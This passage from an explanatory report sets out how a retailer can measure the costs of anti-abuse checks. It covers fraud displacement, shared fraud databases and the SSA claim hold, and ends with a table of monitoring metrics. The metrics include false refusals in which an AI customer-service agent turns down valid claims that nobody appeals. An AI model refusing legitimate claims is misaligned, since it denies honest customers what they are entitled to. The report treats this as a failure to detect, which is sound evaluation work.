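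Abuse can also move to another company. Amazon describes groups that advertise on encrypted messaging services and charge a fee to obtain fraudulent refunds from retailers worldwide. If one retailer becomes harder to defraud, a group can direct its customers to another. The first retailer still saves money, but adding up each company's reported savings would overstate the benefit to retailers as a whole.

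Zhang and colleagues propose databases that let platforms share information about fraud while protecting privacy. Such a database might show whether abusers have stopped or just moved to another retailer, but it could also spread one retailer's mistake to all the others. It should include only confirmed cases, and customers should have a way to correct their entries.

### The closest published field test

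No published field test in retail appears to have randomized an anti-abuse measure and counted both the abuse it prevented and the honest customers it drove away. The closest result comes from another part of the Social Security Administration's campaign. In April 2025 the agency began holding benefit claims made by phone for three days while software checked them for fraud. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025) reports that the checks flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims. Only two claims had a high probability of fraud, and neither was confirmed.

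Meanwhile, the agency processed retirement claims 25% more slowly, and an internal document described a "degradation of public service." The agency soon dropped the hold. It had delayed about 55,000 claims for each likely fraud it found, which is hard to defend on those figures alone. But it had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many fraudsters the announcement deterred or how many honest people put off claiming. The abuse rate was also far below the 2% assumed for the retailer.

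### What to keep measuring

After the test, the retailer needs a few figures to track every month. Repeat contacts are a better measure than customer ratings, because Taobao's customers gave the AI agent low ratings even when it had solved their problem.

The retailer should break each figure down by customers' age, language and disability where it can, though small groups take longer to measure. If 5% of the honest customers it flags belong to one language group, that group will have only about one false refusal a day, and a month of data will give a rough estimate at best. Most retailers don't know which customers have a disability, but they can ask in a voluntary follow-up survey and keep the answers away from reviewers and out of the risk score.

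| Measure | Failure it reveals |
| --- | --- |
| Abandonment among customers later found honest | Hassle drives away people with valid claims |
| False refusals, from rechecking a random sample of refusals | The agent or reviewers turn down valid claims that nobody appeals |
| Time to a person, with people who left the queue counted separately | The retailer has too few reviewers, but abandonment keeps the average wait short |
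| Repeat contacts about the same problem, among honest customers | Conversations end without solving the problem |
| Catch rate on test cases | Reviewers approve false claims |
| Each of these by age, language and disability | A good average hides poor treatment of one group |
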